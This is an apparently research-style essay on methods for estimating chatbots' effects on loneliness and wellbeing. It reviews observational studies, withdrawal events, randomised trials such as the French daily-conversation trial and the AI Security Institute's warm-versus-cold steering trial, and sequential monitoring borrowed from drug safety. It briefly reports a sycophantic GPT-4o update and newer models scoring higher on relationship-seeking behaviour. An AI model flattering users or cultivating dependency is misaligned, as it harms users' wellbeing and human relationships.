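Researchers can also compare each person with herself, asking whether she is lonelier than usual after a month of using a chatbot more than usual. Her temperament and upbringing are the same from month to month, so they cannot explain the difference, even if nobody measured them. A break-up can explain it, because it changes both her chatbot use and her loneliness. The usual version of this analysis also assumes that loneliness one month does not affect use the next, but Folk and Dunn's results give reason to doubt that. People whose use never changes contribute nothing to the estimate.

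A difference-in-differences analysis adds a comparison group:

effect = (users after − users before) − (others after − others before)

If users' loneliness rises from 5.0 to 5.4 while non-users' rises from 4.0 to 4.3, the estimated effect is 0.1 points. The groups can start at different levels, but the researcher has to assume that both would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot.

Yuan and colleagues used this method to study Reddit posts. They identified 3,451 people who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and examined their posts from the year before and the year after each person first appeared in a Replika forum. They compared these people with people who discussed general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who did not post about AI assistants. The voice assistant group resembles a negative control exposure, since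 its members also like talking to machines but mostly aren't looking for a companion.

The timing is a weakness because someone may have used Replika for months before posting about it, which would put some of its effect in the "before" year. People may also start using it at a low point in their lives. Replika will then look helpful if they would have recovered anyway, or harmful if they were still getting worse.

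### Outages, bans and staggered releases

A natural experiment, such as an outage, avoids some of these problems because users do not choose when it happens, so it cuts off contented and miserable people alike. Researchers could compare people's moods during an outage with the same people's moods on similar days, provided the outage did not coincide with something else that affects mood. But most outages last hours, which is too short for anyone to rebuild a friendship. Being locked out is also annoying in itself, and many people would open a rival chatbot.

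Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, which created a possible natural experiment. Researchers could compare changes in wellbeing there with changes in Spain, assuming that the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel and that the ban affected people only by stopping their use. But the effect may be too small to detect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or for one day, and the longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD. If a ban had the same effect on everyone who stopped, 10 per cent of adults used the chatbot, and 70 per cent of them stopped, average loneliness would fall by 0.007 SD. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that, researchers would need to survey about 640,000 people in each country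 before the ban and another 640,000 in each during it.

Surveying only people who already used the chatbot would raise the expected effect to 0.07 SD. If the same people answered both surveys and their scores correlated at 0.7, about 1,900 users per country would be enough. But the first survey would have to take place before the ban, and bans rarely come with much notice. No published study appears to have used a ban or an outage to measure chatbot users' wellbeing.

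Companies often release a feature to some countries or customers before others. Researchers can compare the people who have it with those still waiting, if the order of release was unrelated to how wellbeing was changing in each group. That is doubtful when paying customers come first, since they may be the heaviest users. A company could avoid this problem by randomizing the order. The comparison group should also include only people who are still waiting. If the feature's effect grows over time, a group that received it months ago is still changing because of it, and comparing new recipients with that group can reverse the sign of the estimate.

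### When a companion disappears

There is more evidence on what happens when companies withdraw or alter a chatbot. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, collected 30 such events between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, model replacements and new limits on use. For 19 of them they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures the departure from it. In simplified form, the expected outcome on day t is

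baseline + trend × t + control forums + jump + change in slope × t

where the last two terms apply only from the day of the event, t = 0. The control forums were about films, mental health and Alexa, and they allowed for news or seasonal changes that affect everyone's posts.

For an event of average risk, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose immediately by 10 per cent, and the odds of it expressing stress by 6 per cent. The odds of suicidal expression rose by an estimated 12 per cent, though the 95 per cent interval was also consistent with no change. Events that cut people off from what sustained the relationship had worse immediate effects than other events, including a further 35 per cent increase in the odds of expressing loneliness. Stress declined slowly over the following days.

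The study selected its events partly by their outcome. Unless users lost the companion altogether, an event qualified only if a negative reaction was documented, so changes that nobody minded are missing. The people who post after a shutdown may also differ from those who posted before. The software that classified the posts searched for words and phrases typical of forums on depression or suicide, so it could misclassify a complaint that a company had "killed" a companion as a sign of danger. Do and colleagues describe the results as changes in what communities express, not in individuals' mental health.

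The date of an event can be unclear too. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), ChatGPT's default model switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests, and developers lost access to it in February 2026. A user who spent months expecting to lose the model had no clear "before" and "after". In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and reversed it within days. That update would allow a cleaner comparison of versions, but only for effects that appear and fade quickly.

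The reason for a withdrawal also matters. Do and colleagues attribute half of the 30 events to safety concerns or outside rules. Character.AI, for example, barred under-18s from open-ended chat under legal and regulatory pressure that followed a 14-year-old user's suicide. News coverage of a death could distress users whether or not they lost access. The closure of Moxie, a companion robot for children whose maker ran out of money after a funding round fell through, is closer to an accident, which makes it better suited to causal inference. But Moxie's users were young children, who are a poor guide to how adults respond.

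Another problem with withdrawals is that they compare people who have just lost a companion with the same people while they still had it, whereas the university team wants to know how those people would have fared had they never started using a chatbot. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests over GPT-4o, quotes a user who wrote, "I am in full grief mode today." Such grief is a real harm that a company should consider before retiring a model, but someone could feel it whether the companion had been good or bad for them. Zhao and colleagues' participants, most of whom used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, became less lonely without it, but they had agreed to the break, were paid for it and knew they could go back.

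## What do randomised trials show, and do they match the observational results?

Random assignment balances even unmeasured confounders, such as money troubles or recent break-ups, but a trial measures only the effect of what the researchers assigned. Some researchers have told people to start confiding in a chatbot, some have paid people to stop using one, and others have compared two versions of a chatbot.

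### A month of personal conversations

In the largest of these trials, the French one, Fréget and colleagues asked half of 12,365 adults to have at least one short conversation a day about their feelings, goals or worries, using any AI tool they liked. The other half carried on as usual. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the analysis plan they wrote before the trial began, contains opposite predictions. Daily conversations might help people put their worries into words or keep them dwelling on those worries. They might also encourage people to see their friends or become a substitute for seeing them.

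The plan has 12 measures in three families, with a Romano-Wolf correction within each:

- wellbeing: life satisfaction, two measures of loneliness, and happiness and depression on the previous day;
- relationships: satisfaction with partner, family and friends, and having someone to rely on;
- social contact: lunches alone, dinners alone, and meetings with friends or relatives.

This is close to a small outcome-wide study, with random assignment doing the work of the long list of controls. For each outcome, the researchers planned to fit

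Y₂ = α + βT + γY₁ + θ′X + ε

where Y₂ is the score after four weeks, T is 1 for people assigned to the conversations, Y₁ is the starting score and X is a list of characteristics such as age and household size. The starting score makes the estimate more precise but isn't needed to remove confounding. The coefficient β is the "intention-to-treat" effect, meaning the effect of being asked to have the conversations, whether or not people had them.

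The treatment group was lonelier and less satisfied with life, and reported more depressive feelings. According to Osmonbekov, it also spent less time with friends and family. In their abstract, Fréget and colleagues call the effects "consistently adverse across outcome categories" but give no sizes. A trial this large could detect very small effects. If a fifth of participants dropped out, as the plan assumed, a difference of about 0.04 SD would be significant without correction for multiple tests, and about 0.05 SD would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the five wellbeing measures. The trial is therefore good evidence about the direction of the effects, but significance alone doesn't show that they are large enough to matter.

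Compliance also affects the size. The abstract says that the assignment raised social and emotional use of AI "substantially", but participants counted their own days of conversation. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), explains that people in the control group kept a private count too, since some of them would have talked to an AI about personal matters anyway. To estimate the effect of the conversations themselves, researchers can calculate

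effect of the conversations = effect of being asked / (share who had them when asked − share who had them anyway)

Suppose being asked to talk to a chatbot every day raises loneliness by 0.05 SD, and 60 per cent of the treatment group and 10 per cent of the control group have daily conversations. The effect of the conversations is then 0.05/0.50 = 0.10 SD among people who had them only because they were asked. If people in the treatment group exaggerate their compliance, the denominator will be too large and the estimate too small.

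The French control group had no daily task, so the trial cannot separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of examining one's life every day for a month. Keeping a diary might have had the same effect. In a smaller trial, *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another student chosen at random, or keeping a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot reduced negative mood, but that only the students who texted another student were less lonely after two weeks. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy. With about 99 students per group, though, the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.40 SD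 between two groups, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the chatbot.

The relief that *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found is compatible with no improvement, or a slight worsening, over several weeks.

### An observational study inside a trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that Phang and colleagues also describe. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine combinations of ChatGPT mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants were supposed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The four outcomes, which included loneliness and contact with other people, are part of the battery described earlier.

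In the revised version of the paper, the assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28.

The finding about heavy use is observational because the researchers did not assign how long each participant talked to the chatbot, and randomising the conditions did not make heavy users comparable to light users. To test the effect of heavy use, they would have had to randomise the amount of use, for example by asking a random half of participants to talk for five minutes and the other half for thirty. The conditions they assigned changed average use by less than two minutes a day.

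The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice users ended the month less lonely than text users. Those regressions controlled for daily minutes of use, which the assignment had affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and text users averaged 4.4. Suppose that voice makes everyone talk for longer, and that lonely people talk for longer in every condition. Among people who talk for ten minutes a day, the text users will then tend to be lonelier, because text alone would not have kept them talking that long. Voice will look protective even if it has no effect on loneliness. This is collider bias again, and it can arise even in a randomised trial if the researchers control for something that happened after the assignment.

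The revised result doesn't prove that text and voice are equivalent. With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison of two modes had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 SD. Adjusting for starting loneliness, which strongly predicted final loneliness, would reduce the detectable difference to perhaps 0.10 SD. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

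### Comparing one chatbot with another

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has run larger trials of this kind. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot that behaves like a friend affects people differently from one that behaves like a tool. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour by a chosen amount, to make five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B. These ranged from cold and formal to warm and seemingly eager for a relationship.

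The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions of the model. Participants had a five- to ten-minute conversation with it every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. They combined four questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health, and controlled the false discovery rate.

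The warmer versions made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 SD, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04 SD, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to exclude all but small effects. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06 SD, −0.11 to −0.01).

The warmer versions did affect how people felt about the AI. On 100-point scales, participants were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. For some people, the sadness at parting grew over the month while their liking for the AI fell. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of dependency, and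 they estimate that one extra person showed it for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. The evidence for this is fairly weak (one-sided p = 0.025). A study that measured only health and loneliness would have missed all of these changes.

A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the questionnaires a month later. People who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than this group, while those who discussed their emotions for a month had about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. But they didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so this comparison is observational too. The published figures for politics probably contain an error, because the estimate of 0.09 SD is almost at the bottom of its interval, 0.08 to 0.25.

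*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the institute, assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 60 per cent of the hobby group. Receiving advice lowered wellbeing temporarily, but there was no lasting difference from the control group. If the trial's nine conditions were equal in size, the hobby group had only about 256 people, and the trial could have missed a lasting effect of 0.1 SD.

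### Giving up AI for two weeks

Zhao and colleagues instead assigned 306 ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The control group took a one-day break rather than none, which should have made the two groups' expectations more similar.

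The 0.10 SD fall in loneliness had a p-value of 0.028. The researchers did not correct it for multiple tests because they had registered loneliness as a separate hypothesis. The other two primary outcomes in their main chart, emotional state and psychological wellbeing, did not change significantly. If they had applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all three, the limit for the smallest p-value would have been 0.017, and the fall in loneliness would not have been significant. Social support rose by 0.10 SD and in-person interactions by 0.18 SD, and both results remained significant after correction within their own family of outcomes.

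Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking an AI. Total working time didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the break ended, loneliness was still 0.16 SD lower in the treatment group.

More people dropped out of the control group. About 86 per cent of the treatment group answered the final survey of the two weeks, compared with 74 per cent of the control group, probably because the treatment group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the control group less than $6. Fréget and colleagues planned to check for this problem in their own trial with a method called Lee bounds. It assumes that everyone who would stay in the study with the smaller incentive would also stay with the larger one. Applied to the ChatGPT trial, it works as follows:

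1. The treatment group has an excess of people who stayed only because of their assignment. Their share is (85.9 − 74.3)/85.9, or 13.5 per cent.
2. Nobody knows who they are, so the researcher first removes the loneliest 13.5 per cent of the treatment group and recalculates the effect.
3. The researcher then puts them back, removes the least lonely 13.5 per cent and recalculates.

If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, each removal shifts the treatment group's average by about 0.25 SD, so the effect could lie between a fall of 0.35 SD and a rise of 0.15 SD. These limits are worst cases, and using the starting scores would narrow them. Zhao and colleagues also weighted the people who stayed to represent those who left, and got similar results. Still, the gap in dropout could shift the estimate by more than the effect itself, which is 0.10 SD.

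### An app built for mental health

The most favourable result comes from Mexico. Angelucci and colleagues recruited 1,964 women with mild to severe distress through advertisements about emotional wellbeing. Half received free access to Mindsurf, an app based on cognitive behavioural therapy, and the other half waited six months for it. Access improved mental health by 0.29 SD, which is similar to the effects reported for psychotherapy or medication. It also made women 35 per cent more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month, so the app did not replace human care.

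Use fell quickly. In the first week 82 per cent of the treatment group opened the app, but fewer than 10 per cent were active at six months, and total use averaged about four hours. The benefits lasted anyway, so engagement would have been a misleading measure of the app's success. The researchers also randomly extended some women's access from three months to six, which raised use by 39 per cent but produced no further improvement. They suggest that the women had learned habits early on, such as sleep routines and breathing exercises, and kept them up without the app.

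The women had sought help, and the control group was waiting for it, which tends to make a treatment look better than it would against an alternative. Mindsurf also combines its chatbot with a mood diary, audio exercises and self-assessments, so the trial estimates the effect of the whole package, not the chatbot alone.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Treatment | Comparison | Length | Outcomes | Multiple testing | Main result |
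|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversations with AI | Usual behaviour | 28 days | 12 in three families | Romano-Wolf planned within families | Lonelier, less satisfied, less company |
| UBC News | Daily texting with a chatbot | Texting a student, or a journal | 2 weeks | Mainly loneliness | One main outcome | Loneliness fell only with a human partner |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice; personal or non-personal topics | Text; open-ended topics | 28 days | 4 | Uncorrected p-values in the first version | No significant differences in the revised version |
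| Kirk and colleagues | Warm versions; emotional topics | Cold versions; politics | 4 weeks | 2 health scores, plus attachment and beliefs | False discovery rate | No health effect of warmth; emotional topics slightly worse |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation about a problem | One conversation about hobbies | 2–3 weeks | Mood, wellbeing, following advice | Mainly Bayesian estimates | Temporary dip, no lasting difference |
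| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI | One day without AI | 2 weeks, plus 2 of follow-up | Loneliness, mood, wellbeing, social life, work | Benjamini-Hochberg, but not for loneliness or mood | Less lonely, more contact |
| Angelucci and colleagues | Access to a therapy app | Waiting six months | 6 months | At least seven groups | Measures combined into indices | Mental health 0.29 SD better |

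Differences in comparison groups explain much of the disagreement. Suppose that any daily conversation with a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.05 SD, whatever its tone. A trial that compares chatting with not chatting would show that rise, but a trial that compares a warm chatbot with a cold one would show no difference, because both groups chat. The null results from Kirk and colleagues and from Fang and colleagues are therefore compatible with the French result.

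Differences in content and users are more likely than time spent with the AI to explain why the Mexican women did so well. They used their app for about 240 minutes over six months, while participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial talked to ChatGPT for about 150 minutes in one month. Distressed women can benefit from learning to sleep better, but contented French adults who have to find a personal worry to discuss every evening may gain little and lose time with friends. No trial has varied the product and the type of user separately, so this is only a plausible explanation.

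### From instructed use to ordinary use

In daily life, people decide for themselves whether to confide in a chatbot. A trial that assigns the conversations to everyone estimates

average effect = p × effect on people who would choose them + (1 − p) × effect on everyone else

where p is the share who would choose them. Suppose 30 per cent of people would confide in a chatbot by choice and become 0.10 SD less lonely, and the rest would become 0.10 SD lonelier if they were told to do it. The average effect is a rise of 0.04 SD. The trial would correctly report harm, although the chatbot was helping the people who actually use it. With the signs reversed, a trial could find an average benefit and hide harm to real users.

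Some evidence suggests that choice matters. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Only those who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a person's. The experiments measured the quality of a short chat, so they do not show that the French results would reverse among willing users. A longer trial could use the same design, recording everyone's preference before randomising them and reporting the effects on loneliness separately for people who wanted the chatbot and people who did not.

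People told to use a chatbot can also come to choose one themselves. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whatever their initial preference. When they reanalysed the OpenAI and MIT trial, they found that a month of daily conversations had shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. A four-week trial would end before that shift could affect people's friendships much.

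Nearly all the wellbeing outcomes are self-reported, and people know whether they have been talking to a chatbot. Participants in a study of AI and loneliness may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. This is less of a problem when everyone uses a chatbot and only the version differs, because participants have less reason to expect a particular result. In the French trial, people enjoyed the conversations but still reported worse lives, which is hard to explain by a wish to please the researchers.

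Short follow-up could make the effects look too large or too small. The dip in wellbeing after receiving advice disappeared within three weeks, and the appeal of a warm chatbot faded within four. In the ChatGPT trial, by contrast, participants' sense of competence and autonomy differed between the groups only after the break ended. Loneliness also fell more among people who had held their accounts for longer when they stopped using ChatGPT, whereas daily minutes of use made no difference. If a chatbot's effects build up over years, a month of use by newcomers may show little of them, and a two-week break may undo only part of them.

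The products in a trial also differ from those people use. Luettgau and colleagues filtered every reply from GPT-4o and replaced those that looked harmful. Without the filter, about 1 per cent of participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Models also change over time. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour and found that newer models scored higher, by about one point per year on a ten-point scale, so a result for a 2024 model may not hold for its successors.

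### How far do trials and observational studies agree?

The table sets the trial results beside the observational results described earlier.

| Question | Observational studies | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Does personal or social use make people lonelier? | Folk and Dunn: yes on one question, no significant effect on a broader scale | French trial: yes. Student trial: no improvement with a chatbot |
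| Does use reduce time with other people? | Zhang and colleagues: 0.17 SD less for each extra SD of intensity | French trial: more dinners alone. ChatGPT trial: 0.18 SD more in-person interactions after stopping |
| Does use worsen depression or mood? | Perlis and colleagues: 0.16 SD more symptoms in daily users, but −0.03 SD in the emulated trial | French trial: more depressive feelings. ChatGPT trial: no significant change after stopping |
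| Does heavy use do more harm than light use? | Usually associated with worse outcomes | No trial here assigned heavy use |

The trials and observational studies agree best about time with other people. People spent less time with others in a trial that increased chatbot use and more in a trial that reduced it, as expected if chatbots replace company. In the observational data, heavier use is also associated with less time with others. The figures of 0.17 and 0.18 SD are similar only by coincidence, because one compares heavier and lighter users of Character.AI and the other compares two weeks without AI with one day without it.

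The agreement on loneliness is weaker but still useful. In the French trial, personal conversations with AI raised loneliness even though people were randomly assigned to have them. This makes it less plausible that Folk and Dunn's result was due entirely to illness or bereavement, but it doesn't show that their estimate was the right size.

The evidence on depression is mixed. The emulated trial does not rule out a small rise in depression like the one the French trial may have found. The 0.16 SD difference in the cross-sectional survey seems more likely to reflect confounding, since no trial of a general chatbot suggests that everyday use affects mood that much. However, no trial has compared daily use with no use over a long period.

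None of this measures the bias in the observational estimates. Gordon and colleagues could measure it when they tested observational methods on Facebook advertising, by subtracting the experimental estimate from the observational one, because both covered the same people, adverts and outcomes. The French trial has most of what a similar test would need. Its plan includes regressions of loneliness and the other outcomes on people's social and emotional use of AI before the trial, controlling for age, gender, education, relationship status, household size and the number of friends they had at 15.

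The experimental and observational estimates would have to be in the same units to be compared. Suppose that, before the trial, people whose use was one SD higher were 0.15 SD lonelier, and that the assignment raised use by 0.5 SD and loneliness by 0.03 SD. The experimental effect would be 0.03/0.5 = 0.06 SD of loneliness per SD of use, and the baseline association would be two and a half times as large. Confounding or reverse causation could explain part of the gap. The effects could also really differ, because the baseline association may reflect years of use by people who chose it, while the trial covers one month of use by people who were assigned it.

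The control group would allow a better test. Its members answered the same questions four weeks apart without any instructions about AI, so researchers could relate their initial AI use to their later outcomes, controlling for the initial levels of those outcomes. This would be a small outcome-wide longitudinal study, and researchers could judge how far to trust the design by comparing its results with the experimental estimates from the same survey.

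## How could a live chatbot be monitored this way?

The French trial contains both an experiment and an observational study of the same people. A monitoring system could do both permanently. A panel would answer wellbeing questions all year, and each change to the chatbot would serve as a small experiment among the panel members who use it.

### A panel with experiments inside it

The university team would recruit its panel outside the product, for example by writing to randomly chosen addresses, so that it includes people who have never used the chatbot, have given it up or prefer a rival. The team would randomly divide the panel into thirds and survey one third each month in rotation, so everyone would answer the outcome battery four times a year and new results would arrive every month. Members who use the chatbot could agree to link their accounts, and the company would tell the team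 how long they used it, for what broad purposes, and which version they had. Before seeing any data, the team would publish a plan that fixes the outcomes, controls, subgroups and thresholds.

The company would have to randomise its releases. When it launched a new model, it would keep a random half of the linked users on the old one for three months. It would release optional features, such as a memory of earlier conversations, to different users in random order. The team could also offer randomly chosen members a free subscription, or pay them to stop using the chatbot for a while.

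| Part of the design | Causal question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Panel surveys with a long list of controls | How does using the chatbot affect people, compared with not using it? | Unrecorded events can confound the comparison |
| Linked logs | Does the effect depend on how much people use it, and for what? | People choose their own amount and purpose |
| Holdout from an update | How does the new version affect current users, compared with the old one? | No comparison with having no chatbot |
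| Staggered release of a feature | What do a few extra months with the feature do? | The comparison ends when everyone has it |
| Random offers to start or stop | What does having the chatbot do to people who accept the offer? | Expensive, and usually short |

A holdout gives the most reliable answer of these, but to a narrow question. If A is the old version, B is the new one and 0 means no chatbot, then

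Y(B) − Y(0) = [Y(B) − Y(A)] + [Y(A) − Y(0)]

The holdout estimates only the first bracket, the difference between the new and old versions. Like a trial of warm against cold chatbots, it can't measure the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one. If both versions raise loneliness by 0.10 SD, the company could truthfully say that its update had not made users lonelier.

Small changes can also add up. If 12 updates in a year each raise loneliness by 0.01 SD, the team would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of any one update. A group that stayed on the original version all year would end up 0.12 SD less lonely than everyone else, a difference the team could detect with about 1,100 people per group. But companies retire old models, and it would be wrong to withhold a safety fix for a year. Long holdouts are therefore more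 practical for optional features than for whole models.

### Checking the results every month

Each look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm. According to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, testing one unaffected outcome at five equally spaced points as the data accumulate raises the false positive rate from 5 to 14.2 per cent. Ten looks raise it to nearly 20 per cent, a result that the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits to McPherson. A team that looked ten times at 20 independent outcomes would have about a 99 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, even if the chatbot affected none of them.

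Technology companies have the same problem when they compare two versions of a web page and watch the results on a dashboard. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, show a test of two identical versions that reaches 95 per cent significance at one point. Even when the versions don't differ, someone who keeps checking until the p-value falls below 0.05 is certain to get such a result eventually.

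The simplest remedy is to use a stricter significance threshold at each look. In McPherson's example, a threshold of 1.07 per cent at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 per cent. The threshold can also vary between looks, and the table gives three common choices for a study with three looks.

| Method | First look | Second look | Third look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
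| O'Brien-Fleming | 0.0005 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Haybittle-Peto | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.048 |

Pocock's method gives the best chance of catching a large harm in the first month. The other two methods are less likely to catch it that early, but they keep the final test almost as sensitive as a single uncorrected test.

These methods require the team to schedule its looks in advance, but survey answers often arrive late. Alpha spending, which DeMets and Lan, in *Interim Analysis*, describe for clinical trials, is more flexible. The team chooses a function A(t) that rises from 0 to 0.05 as t, the share of the planned data it has collected, rises from 0 to 1. At look k it sets the threshold so that, if there is no effect,

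P(first false positive occurs at look k) = A(tₖ) − A(tₖ₋₁)

With A(t) = 0.05t, a look after 20 per cent of the data uses 0.01 of the 0.05 allowance, and another at 50 per cent uses a further 0.015. The team can add or move looks during the study, provided the results so far do not influence when it looks.

Alpha spending still needs a planned end, which suits a three-month holdout but not a panel that runs for years. Johari and colleagues' always-valid p-values need no end date. For any rule about when to stop, however much it depends on the data, they satisfy

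P(p ≤ s when the researcher stops) ≤ s

if there is no effect. To calculate them, the researcher measures how much better a range of possible effects explains the data than no effect does, and expresses this as a ratio. The researcher declares a result when the ratio reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the true effect is zero, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, even after years of daily checks. In a simulation in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), researchers tested the data after every ten respondents, up to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, while the always-valid ones stayed below 5 per cent.

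The cost is lower sensitivity. For two groups of n people, if the researcher expects effects of around τ standard deviations, the cut-off for the usual test statistic is

√[2(1 + 1/r) × ln(20√(1 + r))], where r = nτ²/2

With 6,300 people per group and τ = 0.05, the cut-off is 3.04 instead of 1.96. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, the team would need up to about 12,000 people per group, about twice as many as a single test would need. Spotify, which offers both methods to companies that run experiments, therefore recommends scheduled looks to anyone who can estimate the final sample size.

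With 20 outcomes, the team has to correct for both the number of outcomes and the repeated looks at the data. For example, it can divide the 0.05 significance threshold by 20 and then spread the resulting 0.0025 across the looks. The standard formulas assume that each look adds new people. Surveying a different third of participants each month meets this condition for a three-month holdout, but after that the same people answer again and the team has to account for their repeated answers.

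An always-valid test will eventually detect any difference, however small. So if the comparison of users with non-users is even slightly biased, a team that monitors it indefinitely will eventually get a false alarm.

### How drug regulators scan for side effects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already screens individual products against thousands of outcomes. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *Signal Identification in the Sentinel System*, a 2007 law requires the FDA to look for unsuspected harms. It does so in Sentinel, a large network of health records, using tools such as TreeScan, software that calculates a "tree-based scan statistic".

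The investigators first define a tree of diagnoses. The top level has 18 broad categories, such as diseases of the nervous system, which divide into narrower groups and finally into single diagnosis codes. TreeScan then compares patients who took the drug with a comparison group, or with the same patients at other times, on every code and group of codes.

Testing whole groups of related codes helps because doctors record the same problem under different codes. Suppose three seizure codes each have ten cases, seven among people who took the drug and three in a comparison group of the same size. For a single code, chance alone would put seven or more of the ten cases among the drug's users 17 per cent of the time. For the three codes together, 21 of the 30 cases are among users, and chance alone would put that many or more there only 2 per cent of the time.

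TreeScan scores every code and group by how far it departs from what chance would produce. To correct for testing so many, it uses the highest score, much as the Romano-Wolf procedure does. It compares that score with the highest scores from, say, 999 simulated datasets in which the drug has no effect, and raises an alert if the real score ranks in the top 50 of all 1,000. The Sentinel Initiative's *TreeScan Basics* notes that Bonferroni would be too strict, because each group contains the same cases as the codes within it. A Sentinel Initiative project has since adapted the method to repeated analyses of accumulating data.

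Confounding has to be handled separately, so *A novel data mining application to detect safety signals* compared people starting the diabetes drug canagliflozin with similar people starting other diabetes drugs. Choosing one set of control variables for thousands of outcomes is as difficult in these drug studies as in an outcome-wide study. *A General Propensity Score for Signal Identification Using Tree-Based Scan Statistics* compared five candidate sets on four pairs of drugs whose side effects were already well understood.

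An alert is therefore only a reason to investigate. Sentinel's investigators first check whether the side effect is already on the drug's label. If it isn't, they consider which biases could have produced the alert and how strong those biases would have to be, then run further analyses that they specify in advance.

A signal can depend on the period used for comparison. Hu, Shoaibi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, used a sequential method to test 15 outcomes every month among 4.1 million vaccinated children. They found two signals: heart inflammation, a known side effect, and an excess of seizures among children aged two to five, which was new. The researchers had compared the vaccinated children's seizure rates with rates from 2020, but rates in 2022 were more than twice as high. When they used the 2022 rates,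 the seizure signal disappeared. When they used the 2019 rates, it remained for one vaccine in two of the three databases. A chatbot company could make a similar mistake by comparing loneliness in January, after a release, with loneliness the previous summer.

Some signals do turn out to be real. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) analyzed the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people as if the data were arriving month by month. Signals for heart inflammation and severe allergic reactions appeared before the Korean authorities acted on either. A negative control, an intestinal disease unrelated to vaccination, produced no signal.

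A chatbot is harder to monitor than a vaccine. A vaccination has a date and a dose, and Hu and colleagues looked for seizures within about a week of vaccination. Chatbot use varies from day to day, the product itself changes, and any effect on friendships could take years to appear. Finding a comparison group is also harder. Researchers can compare one diabetes drug with another because both groups of patients have the same illness, but users of a rival chatbot are a poor comparison group because they have much the same exposure.

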